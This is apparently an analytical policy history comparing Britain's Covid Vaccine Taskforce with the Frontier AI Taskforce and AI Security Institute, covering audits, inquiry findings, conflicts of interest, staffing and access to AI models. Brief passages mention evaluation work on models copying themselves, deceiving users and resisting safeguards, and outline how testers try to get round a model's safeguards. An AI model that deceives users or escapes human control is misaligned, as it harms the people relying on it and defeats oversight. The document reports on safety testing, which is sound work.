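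The arrangement worked in 2020, when Bingham and Elliott seem to have agreed on most things. If they had disagreed over a contract, Bingham could have appealed to Johnson while Elliott had to satisfy the permanent secretary, and only ministers could have settled the dispute.

### The audit

In July 2020 Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, decided to investigate the Taskforce. He wrote that he hoped his team could "help sharpen your thinking" and point out serious risks while officials were still making decisions. Bingham objected strongly. The Taskforce had not signed any vaccine contracts and did not expect to before the autumn, so she could not see what there was to audit. The Audit Office postponed the start by a month, to August.

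Its report came out on 16 December and explained the risks that taxpayers had accepted. Only one of the first five contracts promised a full refund of the advance payment if the vaccine failed to win approval. Two let BEIS recover part of the advance if the contract ended early, and the other two let it recover nothing. The auditors did not judge whether the vaccines were good value, and they left out the price of each contract because BEIS said publishing it would harm ongoing negotiations.

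Bingham wrote to Davies in January 2021 that the investigation was "poorly conceived in its outline and inadequate in its execution". She said the auditors lacked specialist knowledge and had been unwilling to bring in people who had it. She also said their requests had taken up a lot of the Taskforce's time over five months, and she thought an audit starting between November 2020 and early 2021 would have produced better insights with less disruption. She copied the letter to the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, the committee of MPs that questions officials about spending. The committee held its first hearing of the year on the auditors' report, and the witnesses included Bingham, Elliott and the BEIS permanent secretary, Sarah Munby (Public Accounts Committee, 2021).

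Her complaint about the auditors' lack of expertise is hard to dismiss, because she had made the same objection to the consultants BEIS hired to choose vaccines. An auditor who doesn't understand vaccine manufacturing can check that a supplier's delivery forecast is in the file, but can't judge whether it is realistic. She doesn't estimate how much staff time the audit took, but even a modest number of requests would have burdened a team negotiating several contracts at once.

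Her argument about timing was stronger in July than a few weeks later. Ministers considered the AstraZeneca contract on 27 August. If the auditors had waited until December, they would have begun after BEIS had signed five contracts with an expected cost of £2.9 billion, too late to warn anyone about the terms. MPs would also have waited longer for an independent account of the advances and indemnities. Ministers had good reasons to agree to these quickly and largely in private, but doing so made an early outside check more useful.

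It is less clear that the audit improved any decision. The government agreed Elliott's responsibilities in November, and Jones says the government strengthened its management of conflicts of interest that month after a review. The auditors were at work at the time, but newspapers were also investigating Bingham's interests, and neither Jones nor the National Audit Office credits the audit with either change.

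## The winding up of the Taskforce and the public inquiry's verdict

Bingham left in December 2020, when Britain had only just begun vaccinating. Her deputy, Dix, ran the Taskforce until the following spring, when Sykes succeeded him. The government closed it in September 2022. Bingham had led it for about seven of its thirty months.

The UK government's review of the Taskforce names Bingham and Sykes as the Taskforce's chairs but omits Dix, though his few months in charge covered the most important part of the roll-out, when officials met suppliers daily to keep doses coming. The Taskforce also started planning for boosters in January 2021. Its provisional CureVac order, for 50 million doses aimed at new variants, required no advance payment, so the government lost no deposit when the deal fell through.

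### From four types of vaccine to mostly one

Over the next eighteen months, the government turned Bingham's mixed portfolio into a supply of mRNA vaccine. The review lists the status of each order at the end of September 2022.

| Vaccine | First order (million doses) | Order in September 2022 (million doses) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 40 | 189 | Used throughout |
| Moderna | 7 | 77 | Used from April 2021 |
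| Oxford/AstraZeneca | 100 | 100 | About half used, half offered to other countries |
| GSK/Sanofi | 60 | 7.5 | Order cut |
| Novavax | 60 | 1 to 16 | Order cut; limited use from September 2022 |
| Janssen | 30 | None | Order cut to 20 million, all donated |
| Valneva | 60 | None | Contract cancelled |

Orders for the two mRNA vaccines rose from 47 million doses to 266 million, while orders for the last four in the table fell from 210 million to at most 23.5 million. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the extra spending on Pfizer's original vaccine showed "how little knowledge there was within Government".

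Officials have a better defence than Bingham allows. The Taskforce had paid £19.3 million for COV-BOOST, a trial that compared seven vaccines as a third dose. The government saw interim results in mid-August 2021 and ordered 35 million more Pfizer doses on 23 August. Three weeks later the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation recommended mRNA boosters for nearly everyone eligible. That defence doesn't cover the 60 million Pfizer doses ordered in April, before the trial had any results. It also doesn't rebut her wider argument that a country should keep several types of vaccine in reserve because nobody knows which will work against the next virus.

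The Valneva order was the clearest loss of this kind, because Britain was paying for a factory as well as doses. The Taskforce had agreed to pay to upgrade the French company's plant at Livingston in Scotland, in return for priority supply, a discount on later doses and royalties on exports. Bingham's team wanted a site that could switch to other vaccines or biological drugs when needed.

The government ended the Valneva contract in September 2021, seven months before the MHRA approved the vaccine. The UK government's review lists this among several cuts officials made as they reassessed the country's needs. It doesn't mention any dispute with the company. Britain had little use for the doses by then, because the booster campaign was about to start with mRNA vaccines. But there was still a risk that the spike protein would mutate, which was part of the reason for choosing Valneva.

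Donations to other countries, Johnson's second goal for the Taskforce, came late. By the end of June 2022 Britain had offered the 100 million doses he had promised and delivered 84.4 million. The review attributes the shortfall to weak demand from poorer countries in 2022. This is a fair explanation for the undelivered 15.6 million, but not for the timing, because Britain had donated only 30 million by the end of 2021, when, according to the same review, demand far exceeded supply.

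### The manufacturing centre that never made a Covid vaccine

The third goal was to prepare for future pandemics, and the main project was the Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre at Harwell in Oxfordshire. The idea came from a 2017 workshop led by John Bell, an Oxford professor of medicine. The government committed £66 million, but the builders had not started work when the pandemic began, and the centre could not have opened before late 2022.

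To get round the delay, McCubbin proposed spending the centre's equipment money at Oxford Biomedica, a company that already had a suitable building, and lending it the specialists the centre had recruited. With another £38 million, this created what Bingham calls a "virtual" version of the centre. Oxford Biomedica made the active ingredient for about 76 million of Britain's 100 million AstraZeneca doses.

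Meanwhile the government put a further £93 million into the real centre in May 2020 and £48 million in March 2021, to open it sooner and expand it. The centre was originally meant to produce about 3 million doses, and the new plan was for up to 70 million within months. In April 2022 the centre's board decided to sell it to Catalent, a multinational manufacturer that planned to invest about £120 million in the site.

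Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) treat the project as a failure. They rely on Dix's January 2025 evidence about Britain's lack of manufacturing capacity and a failed attempt to get GSK to make Covid vaccines there. The UK government replies in its review that Oxford Biomedica and factories abroad produced enough. That is true of the Covid campaign, but Bell's group had proposed the centre three years before Covid, and a commercial owner needs to fill its factory with paying work. The review mentions no duty on Catalent to make vaccines for Britain in an emergency.

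The Taskforce also spent £127.3 million on a former veterinary vaccine plant at Braintree in Essex, which never had to make Covid vaccines and now works on manufacturing methods for cell and gene therapies. Bingham still considers it an excellent facility for a future pandemic, though its operators would first have to repurpose it. She is more worried about Britain's lack of capacity to make antibodies in bulk, which she calls "a major vulnerability". In October 2020 the Taskforce invited companies to help build a British plant that could do this, and several volunteered, but she told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that neither BEIS nor the Treasury then showed any interest.

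The government's best answer is the long-term partnership it agreed with Moderna in late 2022. According to *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, a UK government press release from March 2026, Moderna's site in Oxfordshire is now producing vaccines. This is an improvement on 2020, although it depends on one company and one type of vaccine.

### Where the functions went, and whether the expertise followed

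The government wound up the Taskforce in two stages. In August 2021 it became a joint unit of BEIS and the health department, in which the health department handled supply and donations and BEIS handled manufacturing. In October 2022, after the Taskforce closed, supply moved to the UK Health Security Agency, which is part of the health department. Manufacturing moved to the Office for Life Sciences, a unit that the health department now shares with DSIT. The government later turned its AI taskforce into a single permanent body rather than dividing it between existing organisations as it had the Vaccine Taskforce.

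That returned most of the work to the department Vallance had taken it from. This was sensible for supply, because by 2022 the job was once again to buy existing vaccines. The drawback was that in another pandemic, someone would have to bring research, trials, factories and purchasing back together.

The government says nothing essential was lost. Its review calls vaccine supply a "permanent function" of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), and UKHSA (2025) told the inquiry that it now brings together expertise from the Taskforce and other predecessors. But Bingham and Dix think Britain let go of much of the knowledge, capacity and industry contacts the Taskforce had built up.

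Some of this loss was part of the design. Many of the outsiders, like Bingham, had other jobs to go back to, and a department can't transfer secondees who have left as it can transfer contracts and officials to a new agency. The UK government's review doesn't give the number of specialists who moved to the successor bodies. It describes a steering group, apparently a later one than Bingham's, of a chair, a director general, five directors and three advisers covering science, manufacturing and public health. Nobody on that list had Chadha Manek's job of organising trials or Bates's job of dealing with industry.

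The Taskforce's relationships with companies are harder to trace. Bingham says relations with AstraZeneca suffered when the health department refused to buy the company's antibody treatment, after the Taskforce had provisionally agreed to take a million doses. A new agency that took over AstraZeneca's contract would also inherit the strained relationship.

The register of trial volunteers, which cost about £2.5 million to build and launch, is a more concrete case. When asked, 94% of volunteers agreed that researchers could contact them about other diseases. In August 2022 Bingham received an email saying that the register was closing. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the National Institute for Health Research seemed to have little interest in developing it. She sees a promising replacement in Our Future Health, a study of up to five million people whom researchers can contact again about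 trials. But that was a separate project, and the government could have kept the register, which was cheap and already working.

Both sides may therefore be right, since the government is describing responsibilities and its critics are describing people and equipment. A permanent office that buys boosters every year will stay good at that, but it gets much less practice at judging an unproven vaccine from a company it has never dealt with, the skill Britain was short of in April 2020.

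### The Antivirals Taskforce

The government had already tried to copy the Vaccine Taskforce. In April 2021 Johnson announced an Antivirals Taskforce to find drugs that people with Covid-19 could take at home, if possible by the autumn. Its chair, Eddie Gray, had more trouble getting money than Bingham did. In a closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a lawyer for the campaign group Clinically Vulnerable Families recalled Gray's evidence that funding took too long and that the government approved far less of the drugs than he had recommended.

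Sajid Javid, who became Health Secretary in June 2021, gave a similar account. He said that vaccines had an "almost unlimited" budget, which is an exaggeration, but that antivirals had no overall budget. He had to ask the Treasury for each purchase, and its officials questioned the medical case. The government eventually bought two antivirals, but one, Paxlovid, was unsuitable for many people with weak immune systems because it interacts with drugs they commonly take.

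The missing budget may be partly to blame, since Sykes had thought the Vaccine Taskforce could not have succeeded without one, but the two units also faced different problems. Bingham points out that antivirals take longer to develop and work less well, and that Gray's team had only two to consider and little data on them. By the time Gray started, vaccines were working, so another treatment was worth less to the Treasury than the first vaccine had been, though it was still worth a lot to the people whom vaccines could not protect.

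Former members of the Vaccine Taskforce disagree about how much those people lost when the government turned down AstraZeneca's antibodies. Van-Tam suggested that the treatment became less important once the vaccines worked. Dix called most of the official reasons "excuses" and said the real reason was cost.

### What the inquiry concluded

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Module 4 Report*, on vaccines and treatments, on 16 April 2026 and its *Procurement (Module 5) Report*, on protective equipment and other supplies, in July. In her statement on the vaccines report, Hallett, the inquiry's chair, praised the "excellent work" of the temporary taskforces and singled out the Vaccine Taskforce. But she listed it as one of six reasons for success, along with decades of earlier research, Britain's scientific and clinical research base, existing networks, the government's willingness to fund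 vaccines before they were proven, and the MHRA's new approach to authorising them. She called the work "a huge collaborative effort" by government, business and universities. Her account gives the Taskforce plenty of credit, but it does not support the view that outsiders succeeded in spite of the state.

Hallett also cited a study's estimate that Covid vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or older in England, and more than 25,000 in Scotland, by March 2023. The total of about 475,000 leaves out Wales and Northern Ireland. It comes from a model of how many people would have died without vaccines, so it depends on assumptions about infections, immunity and how people would have behaved.

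The UK government's review gives a figure of 123,100 lives saved in England and dates it to September 2020. That date must be a mistake, because vaccination had not begun by then, and the reviewers probably meant 2021. If so, their figure covers about nine months and the one Hallett cites covers more than two years, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

Neither number measures what the Taskforce achieved. Without it, Britain would still have got vaccines, but probably later and in smaller quantities. The Taskforce's contribution is the benefit of having more doses sooner, which could be large because the first doses went to the people most likely to die.

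### A panel of experts for the next pandemic

Hallett made five recommendations. The first, which bears on the Taskforce's work, is for a pharmaceutical expert advisory panel to oversee how ready Britain is to develop, buy and manufacture vaccines and treatments. The other four concern patient data for safety checks, payments to people harmed by vaccines, efforts to increase uptake, and how to evaluate those efforts. She also wants pandemic plans to provide for setting up specialist taskforces quickly and for funding a wide range of vaccines, knowing that some will fail.

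Bingham went further, telling the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that "taskforces should not be required at all", because a competent government would keep developing new vaccines and drugs between pandemics and could adapt them when one came. Hallett agrees that Britain should maintain this capability and "must not allow it to wither". But she expects the government to need a taskforce again, and on the evidence of 2020 she is probably right. No standing team can include a specialist in every technology that might matter, and some good people who would never take a permanent government job will help in an emergency.

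A panel is a modest way to preserve what the Taskforce knew. It resembles Vallance's advisory board of April 2020, which had no power to buy anything. An exhibit published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, apparently written during the pandemic, proposed a stronger body, a National Vaccines Agency with an independent chair from industry and influence over research budgets. The panel could still do useful work that nobody did reliably after 2020, such as objecting when a department is about to sell a factory or close a register. That would require members with current knowledge of the industry, so the government would again have to manage their conflicts of interest.

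On the day the report came out, Starmer (2026), the Prime Minister, welcomed its recognition that Britain had authorised and deployed vaccines at unprecedented speed. He credited the life sciences industry, the public health system and health and care staff. The government's full reply came six months later, on 16 October. The 28-page *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026), issued jointly by the Department of Health and Social Care and the Cabinet Office, explains how the government has considered and acted on all five recommendations and where it will do more.

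## The AI taskforce of 2023 and its investor chair

On 18 June 2023, nine months after the Vaccine Taskforce closed, the government announced that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, would chair the new Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from enormous amounts of text, images or other data and can then handle many kinds of task. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers said they would model the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, giving it "the same agility and delegated authority" and an initial £100 million.

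Rishi Sunak, by then Prime Minister, knew the Vaccine Taskforce well from his time as Chancellor. His government had first compared the AI unit to it in April 2023, when ministers planned a different job for the unit. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money was for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". Ministers wanted AI in public services, with the first pilots within six months, and "sovereign" capabilities for Britain.

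By June ministers were putting safety research first. On 7 September they renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its main job became testing the most advanced models for dangers. The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce dated from an earlier plan that involved buying things, and ministers kept making it after the plan changed.

### How much authority ministers delegated

The June announcement didn't say what Hogarth could approve or up to what sum. For the Vaccine Taskforce, ministers and the Treasury had settled both in detail.

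In a note at the end of its first progress report, in September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce described itself as a "start-up" that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's permanent secretary was the accounting officer, DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament, and the Treasury applied the same controls as to the department's other spending. The permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, had held the same post at BEIS when MPs questioned that department about the Vaccine Taskforce.

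On this evidence, ministers delegated no special spending power. The promise was narrowly accurate, since Bingham couldn't commit public money either. But the Vaccine Taskforce had higher limits and a faster route to ministers, neither of which appears in the note. Hogarth did have wide freedom to choose researchers, partners and topics, which may be all the June announcement meant.

The missing powers probably mattered less than they would have in 2020, because the sums were much smaller. The AI taskforce's £100 million was about a fiftieth of the Vaccine Taskforce's first budget, and close to the £91 million that the Vaccine Taskforce expected to spend on running costs alone. It was also below the threshold at which a single vaccine investment needed Treasury approval.

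Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September that the money so far had gone mainly on recruiting researchers (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Dido Harding, a Conservative peer who had run the government's Covid testing programme in 2020, said £100 million would buy "quite a lot of them". A hundred researchers costing £200,000 a year each, for example, would use a fifth of it annually. For a unit like that, permission to hire quickly and pay well matters more than a panel of ministers.

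### Ian Hogarth

Hogarth studied artificial intelligence at Cambridge, according to The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government’s AI taskforce*, and then co-founded Songkick, a service that helps people find concerts. He later co-founded Plural, a venture capital firm. Since 2018 he had co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey of the field, and he was a visiting professor at University College London. Tech Monitor reported that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* gave a figure of over 40, not all of them in AI.

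He was closer to his subject than Bingham had been to vaccines. Tech Monitor noted that he had criticised the speed at which companies were developing advanced AI. Ministers had picked an investor who was already worried about the industry he invested in. This helped his credibility with safety researchers, though perhaps not with firms that thought the worry exaggerated.

Hogarth got the post by direct ministerial appointment, which doesn't require an open competition. DSIT (2024) defines this as an appointment to an office with no basis in statute, usually a short-term, advisory role. In the eight weeks between the April announcement and Hogarth's appointment, Matt Clifford, the chair of the government research funding agency ARIA, advised on setting up the unit. Bingham's appointment had taken less than two weeks in the middle of a pandemic. Ministers had time for a short competition in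 2023, and they don't seem to have published any account of whom else they considered.

Hogarth, like Bingham, took no salary. Bingham had stepped back from her firm to work full time for seven months, but Hogarth told the Lords that he had to do the job "on top of my day job". He remained a general partner at Plural and held the chair until December 2025. In a written answer to Parliament, a minister gave his commitment as ten days a year, but only for his final term, which began in February 2025 (Murray, 2025). He almost certainly worked far more than that in 2023.

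The Council for Science and Technology had advised in 2018 that such a unit needed a leader with no other job. The director, Ollie Ilott, came closest to fitting that description. He was a civil servant who had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth credited him with "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project. The pairing of Hogarth and Ilott resembled that of Bingham and Elliott, except that this time the outsider, Hogarth, worked part-time.

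Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, which was tidier than Bingham's formal line to Johnson alone.

### His investments

Hogarth's shares in Anthropic raised a more direct conflict of interest than Bingham's fund had, because his unit would test the company's products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was one of the three leading developers from which the taskforce wanted access. The test results could help Anthropic if they were reassuring, or its rivals if they were worrying.

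Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a public register, records what happened to five investments.

| Company | Business | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Develops foundation models | Sold |
| Conjecture | AI safety research | Sold |
| Lakera | Security for AI systems | Sold |
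| Stability AI | Develops image and language models | Arrangement that prevents him from profiting |
| Faculty | Applies AI for businesses and government | Sold, although officials considered it outside the unit's scope |

He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened later. Munby went through his portfolio with him line by line. He called the process "reasonably expensive" and said there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then selling valuable shares to do it.

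He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had a stake in, and not to pass on confidential information. At Plural, he would take no part in decisions about investments within the unit's scope. An exception covered companies he held only indirectly, as a passive minority investor in a fund. Selling his stake in Faculty was wise, because by October the company was one of the taskforce's partners.

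These rules were stricter than Bingham's, because she kept her position in a firm whose funds had vaccine companies among their investors. But the government again told the public too little. Tina Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, said at the September hearing that publishing the measures would protect Hogarth as much as anyone, and he welcomed the idea. Munby replied in a letter to Stowell on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and she could not release it.

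MPs tried again in December, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Munby explained that ongoing updates on large holdings in private companies could affect their value. When Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, said the committee would have to take Munby's word for it, Munby answered that this was how the process usually worked. Munby's point about sales in progress was fair, but the government could at least have named the companies. DSIT first published the register in October 2024, sixteen months after the appointment.

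Clifford, who became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, later faced a similar problem. In the UK Parliament's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, the chair of a Commons committee wrote to the government about its reported decision to let him stay at ARIA while taking a global lobbying role with Anthropic. He had already resigned from ARIA by then. This happened well after his work on the 2023 board, but it shows that ministers and AI companies recruit from the same small pool of people.

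### The first eighteen weeks

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Nitarshan Rajkumar had paused his doctorate to join in April. By mid-September the team had ten researchers, some from AI companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft and others from AI safety research groups. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director but kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research.

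Hogarth told the Lords that companies were offering such people ten times as much to stay in the private sector. Dix's experts had joined at once in 2020, but for an emergency effort that was due to end. The AI taskforce had no obvious end date, and it was asking people to leave a booming industry. It could offer them important work and the chance to build something new.

The unit measured its progress in combined years of research experience, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in early September and 150 by 30 October. The second report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) describes the last jump as tripling the research team's "capacity". This is a weak measure because it rises with every hire, regardless of what the team produces. The same report announced two prominent recruits, Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in testing models for social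 harms. Chowdhury had left by February 2024, according to techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024).

The advisory board had seven initial members. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had worked on making OpenAI's models follow human intentions. Three held national security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were Clifford and a family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. Unlike Vallance's board in April 2020, it had no members who were developing a product the unit would have to judge.

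With so few researchers of its own, the taskforce relied heavily on outside organisations. It had 11 partners by the end of October:

- ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help.
- Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyberattacks.
- Apollo Research studied whether models might deceive the people using them.
- The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders as secondees to design tests for social harms.
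- The remaining seven were Advai, the Center for AI Safety, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, OpenMined, RAND and Redwood Research.

Computing power was harder to get quickly. Researchers need a lot of it to modify a large model or study its inner workings. At first the taskforce worked with the Prime Minister's data science team to find some. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips. The supercomputer's cost came on top of the £100 million. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, told MPs in December that it would be running the following summer. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 dates the launch to July 2025, a year later.

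The taskforce spent much of the autumn preparing for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The taskforce and the summit team held senior-level talks with more than 30 countries, and the researchers prepared ten-minute demonstrations of four risks (deliberate misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress). The summit date gave the unit a deadline, as the hope of a vaccine by the end of 2020 had done for Vallance's team, but demonstrations are much easier to deliver than a working product. A week before the summit opened, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a longer-term AI Safety Institute.

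### Asking for access instead of placing orders

Researchers test a model for danger by checking whether it can do worrying things, such as write software for a cyberattack or explain how to alter a virus. They try to get round its safeguards, and may train it further in one subject to see how far a determined user could push it. Anyone can try some of this on a model already on sale, but testing one before release or examining how it works inside requires the developer's cooperation.

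The June announcement said that AI companies had committed to "early or priority access". In September a minister named the companies as Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI and spoke of "deep access" (Camrose, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). But at the end of October the taskforce wrote that it was still working with the companies "to secure" this access. In December Donelan told MPs that the companies had voluntarily agreed at the summit to testing before release. By then the researchers had evaluated some existing models, but none of the next generation, which was not ready.

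The Vaccine Taskforce had bargained from a stronger position. It could offer a company money in advance, factory space, trial volunteers and protection from lawsuits, and no company could sell a vaccine in Britain without the MHRA's approval. When Moderna's terms looked poor, Bingham's team ordered fewer doses, although Moderna could probably manage without a customer as small as Britain.

The AI taskforce had no order to reduce, because it wasn't proposing to buy the companies' products, and British government spending would have been a minor source of income for them anyway. Companies didn't need permission to release a model in Britain, and Donelan confirmed in December that the government planned no AI bill in that session of Parliament. A developer that refused access lost some goodwill. If the researchers found something alarming, they could tell the company and ministers, but they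 could not stop the release. This gave the taskforce a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tested, which was awkward because its purpose was to stop them "marking their own homework", as Hogarth put it.

The taskforce had something to offer AI companies. Officials at GCHQ and elsewhere know things about cyberattacks and biological weapons that an AI company cannot easily find out for itself, and Hogarth wanted to combine their knowledge with his researchers'. Developers could also tell customers that an independent body had tested their models. Donelan said that every country would eventually legislate, so companies had reason to help the people who would advise on the law. Greg Clark, the Conservative chairman of the Commons committee, was suspicious of the companies' enthusiasm. He pointed out that large firms that are already ahead often like rules that make it harder for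 others to follow.

Voluntary cooperation eventually produced results. DSIT says in its annual report for 2025–26 that the institute has access agreements with the major developers and has tested more than 30 advanced models. The access is voluntary, so the companies can withdraw it.

### Whether the comparison was a good one

Most of those who made the comparison explicitly were ministers. Paul Scully, a junior minister, repeated it to Parliament in May (Scully 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Tech Monitor accepted that the unit would have unusual freedom to make decisions and invest. The best argument for the comparison is that both departments lacked experts, BEIS in vaccine development in April 2020 and DSIT in frontier AI in June 2023. These experts were mainly in companies and universities, and a well-connected investor could persuade some of them to come. Jean Innes, the incoming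 head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, supported the taskforce for much the same reason. She had worked in government and knew how hard it was to find such people quickly.

Other witnesses at the Lords hearing in September doubted the design, although they didn't discuss vaccines. Harding complained that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that the unit seemed to be "single-discipline". Hogarth replied that the unit was only 11 weeks old, that the security risks were the most urgent and that a start-up that tries to do everything achieves nothing. His point about focus was reasonable, but so was Harding's about the mix of skills, a strength of Bingham's Steering Group.

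Ben Brooks of Stability AI welcomed the unit and Hogarth's appointment but wanted the government to invest beyond the few companies at the frontier. He said France had just put €40 million into open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Stability AI made such models, so it stood to gain from the policy, and Hogarth, who was sitting beside Brooks, had invested in the company. Still, the government's own plan in April had been closer to what Brooks wanted. Ministers had not entirely given up that plan. In late November Camrose told a Lords committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that new computing capacity would let Britain acquire its own language model later if it chose to.

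Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who had worked at Amazon, made the most useful objection. He supported having a sponsor at the top of government, but warned that a separate central team learns a new technology quickly and then struggles to spread that knowledge through the rest of the organisation. He also wondered why a unit so concerned with security was not in the Ministry of Defence.

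The Vaccine Taskforce largely avoided the problem Lawrence described because it supplied vaccines, and a nurse could give the Pfizer vaccine without knowing why Dix's team had preferred it to Moderna's. The AI taskforce mainly produced findings about risk, which do little good until a minister, a regulator or a company understands them and acts. Stowell asked Hogarth what the public would get for its £100 million. He said he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw a tangible benefit in daily life. There was no agreed way to measure those outcomes, whereas Bingham's team could count doses.

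## The AI Security Institute since November 2023

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit, the government made the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. According to the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth stayed as chair, the advisory board moved with him, and Sunak promised to keep investing in AI safety for the rest of the decade. The Vaccine Taskforce had closed after thirty months, but after the same length of time, in spring 2026, the Institute was about to get more money.

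The Vaccine Taskforce could finish its work once Britain had enough vaccine. The Institute's work has no such end point, because it tests new models before and after their release, and companies keep releasing them.

Ministers have narrowed the Institute's remit once. At the launch they wanted it to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, by then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at a security conference in Munich. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the new priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

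Kyle also said that the Institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the launch, unless the Institute had already stopped working on bias. This is possible, because Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had hired for her knowledge of social harms, had left a year earlier.

### Three directors in three years

| Post | Person | Background | Time in post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Technology investor | From June 2023 |
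| Director | Ollie Ilott | Civil servant | From 2023 until Beaumont replaced him |
| Interim director | Adam Beaumont | Chief AI officer at GCHQ | Until August 2026 |
| Director | Henry de Zoete | Political adviser and technology founder | From August 2026 |
| Chief strategy officer | Nate Burnikell | Civil servant | From August 2026 |
| Vice-chair | Jade Leung | Led the governance team at OpenAI | Appointed September 2026 |

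Hogarth's last announced term ran to December 2025, but the AI Security Institute's About page still listed him as chair in June 2026. The Institute had updated the page for other appointments, so he had probably stayed on.

None of the three directors made his career in an AI company or a university. Ilott had run the Prime Minister's private office and, according to AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*, negotiated over Brexit. Beaumont came from GCHQ, an intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, which broke the news, described his appointment as confirming the focus on national security. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

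De Zoete looks more like an outsider, because he founded a start-up, Look After My Bills, that went through the American training programme Y Combinator in 2018. But he had also been a special adviser in the Department for Education and spent four years on the Cabinet Office board. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* adds that he was the Prime Minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and led the effort to set up the Institute. Burnikell's government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, records that he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and had earlier worked in the joint Covid-19 taskforce of No 10 and the Cabinet Office. Both men were therefore founders of the organisation they were taking charge of, although UKTN presented them as joining it.

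The outsiders held posts one level down. In June 2026 Leung was chief technology officer, Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist and Chris Summerfield was research director. Irving and Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. This resembles the Vaccine Taskforce, where Elliott dealt with the rest of government while Dix's specialists judged the vaccines.

Two of these three people soon left their posts. On 23 September the government announced that Leung would give up her full-time work at the end of the month for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. By November the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page described Irving as the former chief scientist. Between June and November,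 the Institute changed its director, and its chief technology officer and chief scientist left those posts. Bingham's departure in December 2020 had been just as badly timed, but she had agreed it in advance.

### Staff and pay

The AI taskforce had ten researchers in September 2023. By June 2026 the Institute had more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy staff. A May 2026 New York Times report, republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, gives a total of roughly 100 employees. That figure may cover only technical staff, or the Institute may have grown by June. The Vaccine Taskforce had just over 200 people at the end of 2020.

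The Institute says its technical staff have experience in "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", and its other staff come from No 10, national security, start-ups and large companies, but it doesn't give the share from each. An audit by the National Audit Office found that about 40% of the Vaccine Taskforce's staff came from outside the civil service. A similar count of the Institute's staff would be useful, since its claim to independence depends partly on how many of its testers used to work for the companies they test.

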